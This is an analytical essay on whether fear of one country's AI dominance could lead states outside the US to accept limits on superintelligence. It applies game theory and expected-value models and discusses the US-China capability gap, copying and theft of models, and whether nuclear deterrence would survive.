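# Fear of AI dominance as a reason for states outside the US to accept limits on superintelligence

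## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human performance at almost all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet. Some researchers and officials think the first country to build it could dominate the world, with a lead so large that no other state or group of states could resist it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe this as a possible move from anarchy, in which states have no ruler above them, to hierarchy, in which they do. The idea has already entered politics, and they quote President Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

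Several groups of researchers have proposed a restraint agreement, in which states would promise not to build superintelligence, or to build it more slowly, and would accept checks that they are keeping that promise. Their main argument is usually that such a system might escape human control and harm everyone. Would a government that didn't believe in this danger still have a reason to accept limits on AI, including its own, because it feared being dominated by another country?

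For the answer to be yes, five premises have to hold:

1. The first state to build superintelligence could dominate the rest.
2. A state outside the United States would rather see a halt, with nobody building superintelligence, than run that risk.
3. Having joined a restraint agreement, the state would keep it.
4. Joining beats the state's other options, such as racing, siding with the likely winner, or staying out while others hold back.
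5. Enough states would share the cost to make the agreement bind the leader, meaning the state most likely to get there first.

Each of these premises could be false even if the others are true. Scholars dispute premise 1. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. But even if a government is unsure of premise 1, a modest chance of something close to conquest may be enough to make it afraid, depending on how bad it thinks that outcome would be.

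### Why leave out loss of control

The standard reason for restraining AI development is the risk of losing control of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, calls for a halt until researchers have solved the critical problems of aligning advanced AI with human values, and expects other countries to sign once they understand the risks better. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that states willing to negotiate would probably share the conviction of the leading AI figures who signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a game-theoretic model in which a moratorium becomes attractive as states come to see an uncontrolled system as more harmful. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading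 American AI companies, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and listed losing control of AI systems as the first risk.

None of this persuades a government that doesn't believe in the danger. Trump has called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*. Chinese officials have warned of AI-driven threats to security and governance, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), but it is unclear whether those threats include a system that escapes everybody's control. This evidence doesn't show that governments in general reject the risk. Still, an argument that doesn't depend on the risk would also apply to governments that reject it, and would give the others a second reason to accept limits.

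Leaving out the risk of losing control also makes the argument harder. Roussel and colleagues call an uncontrolled superintelligence a public cost because it threatens both the developer and its rival, so it gives the leader a reason to stop. Fear of dominance doesn't, at least not directly, because the leader may fear losing the race but has no reason to fear winning it. Premise 5 is on the list for this reason.

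Fear of dominance is more often used as an argument for racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. It considers these outcomes equally bad. A government that cares above all about its own survival will build, because building carries the lower risk. If there were no risk of losing control, the case for building would be stronger, since the risk from building would fall to 0 while the risk from holding back would still be 20 percent.

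A state with no realistic chance of building superintelligence first can't make that trade. It faces the risk of someone else's dominance whatever it does alone, and an agreement is one of the few things that might lower that risk. If fear of dominance can ever motivate restraint, it seems most likely to do so in these states.

### Who could win, as of late 2026

American companies lead, Chinese companies follow some months behind, and no other country's companies are close. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 every model at the top of its capabilities index came from the United States, while Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. Measurements from 2026 mostly agree. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a test by the US government's center for AI standards, rated a Chinese model released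 in June as similar overall to an OpenAI model from the previous December. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the best public American model 65 points on one composite index and the best Chinese model 47, and put the gap at up to nine months if China's access to chips and to American models' outputs keeps shrinking. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported an analyst's finding that the best Chinese model was only 3 percent behind on a benchmark called LiveBench, but a small gap in scores can still be a gap of several months, and only three of the top 15 models on that benchmark were Chinese. The United States also has far more computing power for AI. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at about nine times China's, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s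 AI runs on American chips* at roughly 16 times. Among models from other countries, France's Mistral Medium 3 scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, when OpenAI's o3, a month older, had about 147 and a Chinese model from January had 139. The index credits Google DeepMind's models jointly to the United States and the United Kingdom, but the parent company, Google, is American.

This makes the United States the leader and China the one near rival, a state that is behind but could realistically win. Russia, India and the United Kingdom are middle powers, which have economic, technical or military weight but can't expect to come first. A lead of some months in today's models gives each government a rough idea of its odds, but it doesn't settle who will reach superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees an American win.

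### Three games

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The players here are states. In the simplest version, each player has two strategies, to build superintelligence or to hold back, and each pair of choices leads to one outcome. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player likes an outcome, all things considered. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

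Roussel and colleagues explain equilibrium with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather have company than their favorite coffee. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. So a game can have more than one equilibrium, and a player in one may prefer another.

In each cell of the tables below, the first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's. For the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, the numbers only rank the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

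**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the table, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back if B holds back, and 2 by building and 1 by holding back if B builds. Building is therefore better for A whatever B does. The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is that both build and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. The usual objection to a moratorium follows the same reasoning. According to Roussel and colleagues, critics grant that states might be better off if all of them stopped, but reply that each one still has an incentive to carry on.

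Both sides in this game gain if an agreement holds. Signing it doesn't change the payoffs, but inspections and penalties might. If the other parties could reliably catch a state that builds alone and cut its payoff from 4 to 2, each state would do better to hold back when its partner does.

**Trust dilemma**

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

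The only change is that each state now ranks a mutual halt first and building alone second. Even with loss of control set aside, a state might prefer a mutual halt because building could provoke a war or give too much power to whoever runs the project at home. Each state now does best to hold back if the other holds back, but still does best to build if the other builds. So there are two equilibria, and which one the states end up in depends on what each expects the other to do.

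Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a game of this kind. They value a mutual halt at 10 for each side and a mutual race at 1. If only one state builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order with the row player first, gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but their explanation requires it to go to the state that builds.) If p is the chance that the other side holds back, then holding back is worth 10p on average and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above one in nine, which requires very little trust. The threshold is this low mainly because a mutual halt is valued at 10. Their case for such a strong preference rests on three dangers of racing, namely war, loss of control, and the concentration of power inside the winning state, and only two of these can be used in the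 argument here.

**Constant-sum game**

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 50, 50 | 10, 90 |
| **Leader builds** | 95, 5 | 70, 30 |

This time the numbers are shares of world power, invented for illustration, and their size matters. The two shares in every cell add up to 100, so one side's gain is always the other side's loss. If both build, the leader expects 70 and the rival 30. A halt that left each with 50 would move 20 from the leader to the rival. No treaty wording can change this, because no cell is better than another for both sides. If states cared only about their share of world power, fear of dominance would give the rival a strong reason to want a halt and the leader an equally strong reason to refuse one.

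However, payoffs need not add up to a constant even when shares of power do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that the United States and China would each value a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources more than a 20 percent chance of having everything. For example, suppose a state values a share at its square root, so that each additional slice matters less to it than the one before. A guaranteed 20 percent is then worth about 0.45, while a 20 percent chance of the whole is worth 0.2. Two such states can both gain from a deal that removes the risk of ending up with nothing, even though the total they are dividing is fixed.

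### Joining an agreement and keeping it

MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that once superintelligence exists, the winner of the race no longer has an incentive to share. Both sides would sign an agreement before the race is over, but the winner would want to abandon it afterwards. A state that is willing to sign may therefore not be willing to comply later.

An agreement passes the participation test if a state does better under it than without it. Economists call this condition individual rationality. It passes the compliance test if a state, once it has joined, does better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it. This is incentive compatibility in the narrow sense, but people often use "incentive compatible" loosely for both conditions and then mistake a good reason to sign for a reason to comply.

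Assuming that both states race if there is no deal, the tables show that a state can pass one test and fail the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each state passes the participation test (3 from the deal against 2 from a race) but fails the compliance test, because cheating on a partner that holds back yields 4. In the trust dilemma, each state passes both tests as long as it believes that the other is holding back. That belief needs support, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes assurance against secret AI projects one of its key aims. In the constant-sum game, the rival would join (50 against 30) and then cheat (90 against 50), while the leader wouldn't join.

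In the participation test, "without the agreement" can also mean two different things. If the deal would collapse without a particular state, that state is choosing between a halt and a race, and premise 2 alone gives it a reason to join. If the others would go ahead regardless, the state can free ride, benefiting from the halt while they bear the burdens. A government might therefore prefer a world without superintelligence and still do best by not signing, so premise 4 needs its own support.

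Many states would give up little by making the central promise, not to build superintelligence, because they couldn't build it anyway. They would find it harder to decide whether to sacrifice money, trade or diplomatic goodwill to make the United States and China keep the same promise. A state can pass both tests without agreeing to do that.

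## What another country's superintelligence would cost a state

A state that lost a race to superintelligence could be eclipsed economically, with another country producing most of the world's output. It could become militarily helpless, above all because its nuclear weapons would no longer deter anyone. It could also become politically subordinate, with its government having to do what another government wants on matters it cares about. People often use "dominance" to mean all three losses, but a state can be eclipsed economically without suffering the other two.

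Suppose, for illustration, that a country starts with a quarter of world output, and superintelligence lets it grow by 30 percent a year while everyone else grows by 3 percent. It passes half of world output during the fifth year and reaches about 77 percent after ten. By then the rest of the world is a third richer than at the start and has not been invaded. No large economy has ever sustained growth like that, but in a 2023 survey of experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half the participants saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

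Nuclear weapons can protect a state from invasion even when a rival's economy is far larger. James Fearon gives the example of North Korea in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. North Korea has 7 percent of the United States' population and a tiny economy by comparison, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, a country so much smaller and poorer than its rival would have needed a powerful ally. A state with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector still needs one, and falling far behind economically could fairly directly leave it unable to defend itself.

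A state can become politically subordinate without a military defeat. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Fable 5, Anthropic's latest model, and the company responded by switching it off for everyone. Access returned on July 1. A government whose banks, hospitals and ministries ran on a foreign superintelligence would have to consider the risk of losing access every time it disagreed with the supplier.

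### How a lead could become dominance

The fear that one country could inflict all three losses rests on a chain of four steps.

1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research. They write the code, run the experiments and find better ways to train the next systems, which then do the same work faster. Researchers call the runaway version of this an intelligence explosion.
2. A small lead grows. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when automation makes its research ten times faster. In the seven months before its rival reaches the same point, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 70 months at the old pace, or nearly six years. The rival then speeds up too, but going at the same speed as the leader doesn't close the gap.
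3. The leader puts its AI to work in the rest of the economy, where it designs chips, robots and factories and does much of the labor that people do now.
4. The leader turns its industrial and scientific advantage into weapons that other states can't resist.

Delaney describes roughly this sequence in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He adds that the leader could use its early advantage to interfere with rivals' AI projects and stop them from catching up.

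Katzke and Futerman assume, without arguing for it, that superintelligence would meet two conditions for a decisive military advantage. First, it has to produce a sudden leap in military capability. If the improvement were gradual, other states could build their own systems and keep up. They would also see the danger coming and could threaten or attack the leader's project before it was finished. Second, it has to undermine nuclear deterrence, since a state that can still destroy its attacker's cities isn't helpless.

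The size of a country's lead matters more than whether it reaches superintelligence first. Delaney says that getting there a week before China wouldn't automatically make the United States supreme. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) picture AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country might have to be at level 30 to defeat one at level 15, and it is unclear whether any country could get that far ahead. People who want to race seem to assume that at some point a lead of one level will be enough.

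### Whether the lead is growing

AI is already speeding up AI research to some extent, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said their own models accelerate their research, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. If both sides are speeding up, the leader gains less than is assumed in step 2.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are skeptical that the process has gone far. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The results predate the newest models, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve. AI could also speed up research a great deal without writing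 a good paper. Much of the work is software engineering, where a program either passes its tests or doesn't, and Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI has improved rapidly on this kind of task.

If the leader's research were already running away from everyone else's, its lead over China should be widening. The measurements from 2026 don't agree on whether it is:

- The UK's AI Security Institute put the best openly downloadable Chinese models four to seven months behind the American frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.
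- CAISI found the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and concluded that the gap was growing. The Decoder noted that an independent index showed a roughly constant gap.
- Stanford University's 2026 AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*.

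Part of the disagreement comes from differences between tests. Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defense researcher, found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones, according to Hindustan Times. Rankings also change quickly. The Chinese model Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on one index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

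So the lead is probably four to ten months, perhaps a little more if American companies are holding back better models than the ones they sell. Nothing here looks like an intelligence explosion, but this is fairly weak evidence about the future because, by the reasoning above, the gap would stay steady until AI does most of the research and then grow rapidly.

### Copying, theft and sabotage

Followers have an advantage too, because catching up is cheaper than going first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American models (distillation), buy the same training data months later at a lower price, and adopt methods that American companies have already proven. According to an estimate from the think tank IFP that ChinaTalk relies on, the American companies' advantage in computing power should give them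 a lead of about 13 months, and distillation cuts that lead by about half.

A rival government can also steal a model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level keeps out the most capable states. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and moving up would take much longer than a few months. If theft fails, a rival that expects to lose everything may turn to sabotage or even missile strikes.

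These are good reasons to doubt that the leader could get very far ahead under present conditions, but the leader can change some of those conditions. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. A government that considered superintelligence decisive might also forbid companies to sell their best models, so rivals couldn't distill them. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. If AI progress were ten times faster than it is today, a lead of that length would equal more than a decade of progress at today's pace. A stolen model would help, but the thief would still need enough chips to run and improve it, and China has far fewer than the United States.

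States further behind in AI depend on models that others choose to share. Several Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best of these trailed the closed frontier in cyber capabilities by only six to seven months. A middle power can therefore get fairly close to the frontier today without building its own models. But it has no guarantee that Chinese companies will keep publishing theirs once those models matter to the military balance.

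Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the objection that an intelligence explosion might happen too fast for any of this to prevent one country's dominance. Their main reply is that an explosion would make humans more likely to lose control, in which case no country would end up dominant. Setting loss of control aside leaves only their arguments about theft, copying and sabotage, which they admit are inconclusive. They lower the payoff from racing alone only modestly, from 4 to 3, which equals the payoff from mutual restraint.

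### From better AI to more weapons

Even a country with a very large lead in AI would have to build weapons and reorganize its forces before it could threaten others with conquest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no country is likely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance, drawing on Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's study of earlier general-purpose technologies, *Engines of power* (2023). In their view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and robotics has progressed too slowly for AI to build them quickly. Fearon similarly argues that even if an AI system produced a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, people would still have to build the production lines, settle thousands of small decisions and reorganize the units that use it.

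Kapoor and colleagues consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organizations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), compared AI to electricity and the internet.

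If they are right, step 3 is slow, which helps the follower. A rival seven months behind in AI would have equally good systems long before the leader finished its first new weapons factory. The usual reply is that superintelligence would remove the bottlenecks, since it could design and run the factory and build the robots that work in it. Kapoor and colleagues call this view technological determinism and point out that many heads of AI companies hold it. Nobody can settle this by looking at today's models, because the disagreement is about what much better ones could do. Medicine may also be a poor guide to how quickly a frightened state would build weapons, because war and fear of war have made governments reorganize much faster than hospitals do.

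Slow diffusion also changes which country might win. Katzke and Futerman note that a country could gain more from spreading AI through its economy than from developing it first. Stanford's index finds that China leads the world in installing industrial robots, so China might do better in a long contest over factories than in a short one over algorithms. India and the United Kingdom would still have reason to fear another country's dominance, but they might have more to fear from China.

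Gradual change doesn't protect every state either. Katzke and Futerman use the Industrial Revolution as their model of a transition in which other states could keep up. Several European powers did keep up with Britain, but much of Asia and Africa fell behind and came under European rule over the following century. The argument from slow diffusion is therefore reassuring mainly for states that have the industry and money to adopt the technology themselves. It offers little protection against being eclipsed economically, which could happen over 20 years as well as over two.

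### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

China, Russia, India and the United Kingdom all have nuclear weapons, so whether the leading state could conquer them depends on the second of Katzke and Futerman's conditions. Superintelligence could cancel a nuclear deterrent by enabling either a first strike that destroyed every weapon the victim might retaliate with or a defense that stopped nearly all of them.

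Fearon thinks a successful first strike and a perfect missile defense are both unlikely. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. That would take thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, so the attacker could never be confident of success. The defender could make the job harder by using decoys and cutting its command systems off from outside networks. Even a perfect missile defense wouldn't stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Fearon suggests that a small bomb could be smuggled into a country, as huge quantities of drugs already are. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses. Delaney reaches a similar conclusion about more exotic methods, such as swarms of tiny drones that jam missile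 launchers, and expects that dozens of warheads might survive such an attack.

Rendall and colleagues are less reassured. They suggest that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon objects that this kind of argument leaves no basis for choosing a policy. If superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow, he writes, the only rational course would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing for it wouldn't make sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. He means this as an objection to assuming that superintelligence would have such powers, but a government that does assume it has an argument for a halt.

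Fearon's case is convincing for a state that has a well-hidden arsenal and faces a threat of invasion, but its scope is limited. He accepts that AI could help an attacker seize territory of marginal importance, and that a one-sided advantage in cyberattacks could greatly strengthen conventional operations, at least for a while. States would have to spend heavily to keep their deterrents safe, and the resulting arms race would carry its own risks. No government would use nuclear weapons in response to pressure such as unfavorable trade terms, restricted access to AI, or a foreign campaign to influence its elections. A nuclear-armed state may therefore be safe from conquest but still open to considerable subordination.

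### What the loser might be left with

The winner might not use its power against the loser. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which the United States would almost certainly get its way, from an overwhelming one, with which it could do so while giving up almost nothing. A winner with only a decisive advantage might leave China alone, because crushing it would use up resources that could go into the winner's own explosive growth and would sacrifice the gains from trade. The winner might also lose some cities if any Chinese warheads survived. If left alone, the loser might do quite well, since it could buy new medicines and cheap goods, and its people could become much richer than they are now, as in the invented example above.

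A state that lost the race to superintelligence would have no way to make sure that the winner left its government in place. Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments it saw as a challenge to its core interests, and that any promises it made beforehand would be hard to enforce once ordinary international pressure had stopped working. He suggests that the United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that it would want to limit itself in this way. Americans' public statements may not reassure other states either. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope that a coalition of democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so officials in Moscow and Beijing may find this prospect unappealing.

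At worst, a state that loses the race to superintelligence could be conquered or have its government overthrown. It might instead remain formally independent but follow another country's instructions. At best, it could be wealthy and fairly free under a power it can't resist. An ally of the winner has more reason than an enemy to expect one of the better outcomes. A state with a secure nuclear arsenal may be able to prevent conquest or overthrow, whoever wins.

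### Acting on an uncertain fear

A government doesn't have to settle any of these disputes before it acts. Karl Mueller, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Even if a disarming first strike is impossible, a state might attack because it fears that a rival will soon be capable of one. Rendall and colleagues add that states have fought preventive wars because they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. In a milder example, US models have led on the main measures for years, yet Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* finds that many Americans still worry about losing to China. Qian attributes this worry more to perceived threats than to measured gaps.

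States can also underestimate what they would lose. Rendall and colleagues expect that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no experience of it. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. His estimate is not higher partly because influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence.

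For a government that does take the possibility seriously, how bad the outcome would be can matter more than how likely it is. Suppose it rates a world where nobody builds superintelligence at 0, growing rich under another country's power at +10, and conquest at −100. If losing the race can only lead to one of the last two, the government is better off with no superintelligence whenever the chance of conquest is above 1 in 11. If its nuclear weapons rule out conquest, and the worst it can expect is a subordination it rates at −20, the chance of that outcome would have to be above 1 in 3. A government that values its independence so much that it rates even growing rich under another country's power below 0 would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, however kind it expected the winner to be.

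## Which states would rather nobody built it

A government that compares a halt only with defeat leaves out the chance that its own country will win. A simple model brings that in. Suppose a state wins the race with probability p, and rates victory at w, defeat at l and a halt at q. Each rating covers everything the government cares about, from its security to its hospitals. If the race goes ahead, the state can expect an average of

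pw + (1 − p)l

It prefers a halt when q is greater than that, which happens when its chance of winning is below a threshold:

p < (q − l) / (w − l)

The top of the fraction is how much better a halt is than defeat, and the bottom is how much better victory is than defeat. The model assumes that somebody wins if there is no halt, that the winner keeps control of its AI, and that a halt would hold. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

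Suppose a state values victory at 100, a halt at 60 and defeat at 0. It will then prefer racing to a halt only if its chance of winning is above 60 percent. A leader with a 70 percent chance expects 70 from the race, so it refuses a halt. A near rival with a 25 percent chance and a middle power with a 1 percent chance expect 25 and 1, so both accept.

Two states can't both have a better than 60 percent chance of winning, because their chances can't add up to more than 100 percent. The same is true of any threshold of one half or more. So if governments agree on the odds and rate the outcomes alike, at most one of them can prefer the race. If the threshold were 60 percent and the leader's chance were 55 percent, every state would prefer a halt.

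### How the winner treats the losers

These results are sensitive to how well losers expect to be treated. Suppose the winner would share its medicines, trade fairly and mostly leave other governments alone, so that defeat is worth 50. The threshold falls to 20 percent, and the near rival, with a 25 percent chance of getting 100, now prefers to race. If it loses, it is only 10 points worse off than under a halt. If defeat is worth 70, losing is better than a halt, so even a state with no chance of winning prefers that the race go ahead.

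The table gives what each state expects from the race. A halt is worth 60 to all of them.

| | Chance of winning | Defeat worth 0 | Defeat worth 50 | Defeat worth 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | 70% | 70 | 85 | 91 |
| **Near rival** | 25% | 25 | 62.5 | 77.5 |
| **Middle power** | 1% | 1 | 50.5 | 70.3 |

The near rival stops wanting a halt when defeat is worth about 47, and the middle power when it is worth almost 60. But if the winner is harsher and defeat is worth −100, the threshold rises to 80 percent and even the leader wants a halt. Fear of dominance therefore gives states a reason to want a halt only if they expect the winner to treat them fairly badly.

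A philosophy teacher's 2026 blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, contains a similar result in its footnotes. The post gives each side an even chance of winning, values a halt at 0, and makes losing as bad as winning is good. If there is no risk of losing control, a race is also worth 0 on average, so neither side prefers one to the other. If losing is less bad than winning is good, both sides prefer to race, which the author calls Deadlock. If one side is more likely to win, it can prefer to race even though the other doesn't. The author says nothing very interesting follows from these variations. That is fair in a post about losing control, but without that risk the variations determine whether either side wants a halt.

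If losing the race isn't so bad, states have less reason to rush, but they also have less reason to want a halt in which nobody wins. Two published models seem to point the other way, but neither includes such a halt. Roussel and colleagues find that states have more room to agree on a pause when the winner's advantage over the loser is smaller, but a pause in their model only makes the contest slower and safer. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise find that cooperation is easier when the second country to get the technology does nearly as well as the first, but in their model exactly one country is certain to build it. A leader who convincingly promised to be generous might slow the race down and also persuade other states that they didn't need to stop it.

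Promises to share the benefits are hard to believe because a dominant state could break them without much fear of punishment. Suppose the leader promises the losers terms worth 70, and a broken promise would leave them with 0. The near rival would prefer the race to nobody building superintelligence only if it thought the leader was more than 67 percent likely to keep its promise. The middle power would need that likelihood to be about 85 percent, because it has almost no chance of winning the race itself.

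The losers might be able to make such a promise more reliable. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has proposed that middle powers use their economic and military leverage, while they still have it, to make sure any superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. If this worked, the middle powers would fear defeat less and have less reason to ask for a halt.

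A middle power may also expect much better treatment from one winner than from another. Suppose it rates an ally's victory at 80 and anybody else's at 0. If its ally is the leader, it expects 57 from the race, which is only slightly worse than a halt. It would prefer the race if the ally's chance rose from 70 to 75 percent. If its ally is the near rival, it expects only 21. *Diplomacy during AI takeoff* similarly suggests that some states will back the wrong country, find that they have invested too much to switch, and try to slow down the likely winner instead.

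### What the world would give up

A halt could delay or prevent medical advances that would save many lives. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent a large share of these deaths. In his simplest model, people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 years with it if medicine kept everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Building it immediately, rather than never, would then raise life expectancy unless it had more than a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 percent.

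Bostrom argues against people who fear that AI will kill everyone. In his more detailed models, it is sometimes best to wait a few years while researchers make AI safer. If we set aside loss of control, that reason to wait disappears and the case against a halt is strong. A government that still wants a halt has to believe that avoiding foreign dominance is worth the years of life lost to the delay.

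The medical benefits weaken support for a halt most if the losers get them too. Suppose new cures are worth 20 to any state that has them. If only the winner gets them, victory is worth 120 and the threshold falls from 60 to 50 percent. If everyone gets them, victory is still worth 120, but defeat is worth 20, and the threshold falls to 40 percent. A winner would probably sell at least some of its medicines to other countries, since it could make a profit and give up very little power.

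It is less clear that governments would think this way. Bostrom's simple model leaves out a government's wish to stay independent. In the comments below *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, its author doubts that people in government consider life extension at all. A reader replies that they will start to at about the same time as they start to take extinction risk seriously, because both follow fairly obviously from taking superintelligence seriously. The reader is probably right about leaders who come to believe in superintelligence, many of whom are old enough to have a personal interest in life extension.

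What a state gives up by accepting a halt also depends on what the halt covers. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could eventually be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year to the world economy, but much of that might not require superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think several narrow systems, each better than humans at its own job, could plausibly bring economic benefits similar to a general system's. If an agreement allowed such systems, states could keep using AI to look for new drugs and run factories, and a halt might be worth 80 rather than 60. The threshold would then be 80 percent, and the leader in the first example would accept.

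The length of the halt also matters. If states stop because they fear losing control of superintelligence, the halt can end once researchers know how to control it. That knowledge would not end a halt based on fear of dominance, because the other governments are afraid of an AI that reliably obeys one government. They would have to settle who would control the technology before they could safely allow it, and the benefits they gave up would add up in the meantime.

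### Survival and gain

Governments also differ in how much they want to win. Defensive realism, a theory of international relations, holds that states care most about their own survival and security, and act mainly to prevent threats to them. Katzke and Futerman adopt this view in their argument against racing, and count being at an adversary's mercy as one of the worst things that can happen to a state. For a state with these priorities, victory is hardly better than a halt, since it survives either way. If it values victory at 100, a halt at 95 and defeat at 0, it should prefer a halt unless its chance of winning is above 95 percent. Even a leading state with a 70 percent chance of winning should therefore want a halt.

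Katzke and Futerman assume that states behave this way, without trying to prove it, because Americans who want to race usually say they want protection, not conquest. If they are sincere, a reliable halt would give the United States what it wants at less risk. If the United States still refused, its government would either distrust the halt, be very sure of winning, or want something more than safety.

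Under the theory, some states also have less reason to worry. If a government cares only about survival and its nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion, losing the race isn't much worse for it than a halt. Fear of dominance gives it a strong reason to stop the race only if it also cares about its freedom of action or doubts its deterrent.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example with two much more ambitious states. The United States and China each have 10 units of resources today. Each would have 10,000 if it became dominant and 1 if the other did. Both value every tenfold increase in resources equally, so if defeat is worth 0, today's 10 units are worth 1 and dominance is worth 4.

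Forethought uses the example to argue for sharing future resources, but the same numbers also apply to a halt that leaves each side with its 10 units. A country would prefer racing to a halt if its chance of winning were above only 25 percent. Two countries with even odds would therefore both rather race, although the loser would end up with a tenth of what it has now. Both would much prefer an agreement to build superintelligence and take 5,000 units each, and either would reject that only if its chance of winning were above about 92 percent. The risk of a bad defeat isn't enough to make states want a halt if they expect victory to bring a thousand times what they have now and really want those extra resources.

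Governments today mostly worry about rivals, borders and elections, and few seem to be planning for a thousandfold increase in resources. They probably care more about preventing a rival's dominance than about gaining such resources themselves, at least until superintelligence looks near. However, *Superintelligence 28*, a summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, warns that extra resources may not lose their appeal as quickly in the future as they do now, for example if they can be used to extend people's lives.

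### Confidence and doubt

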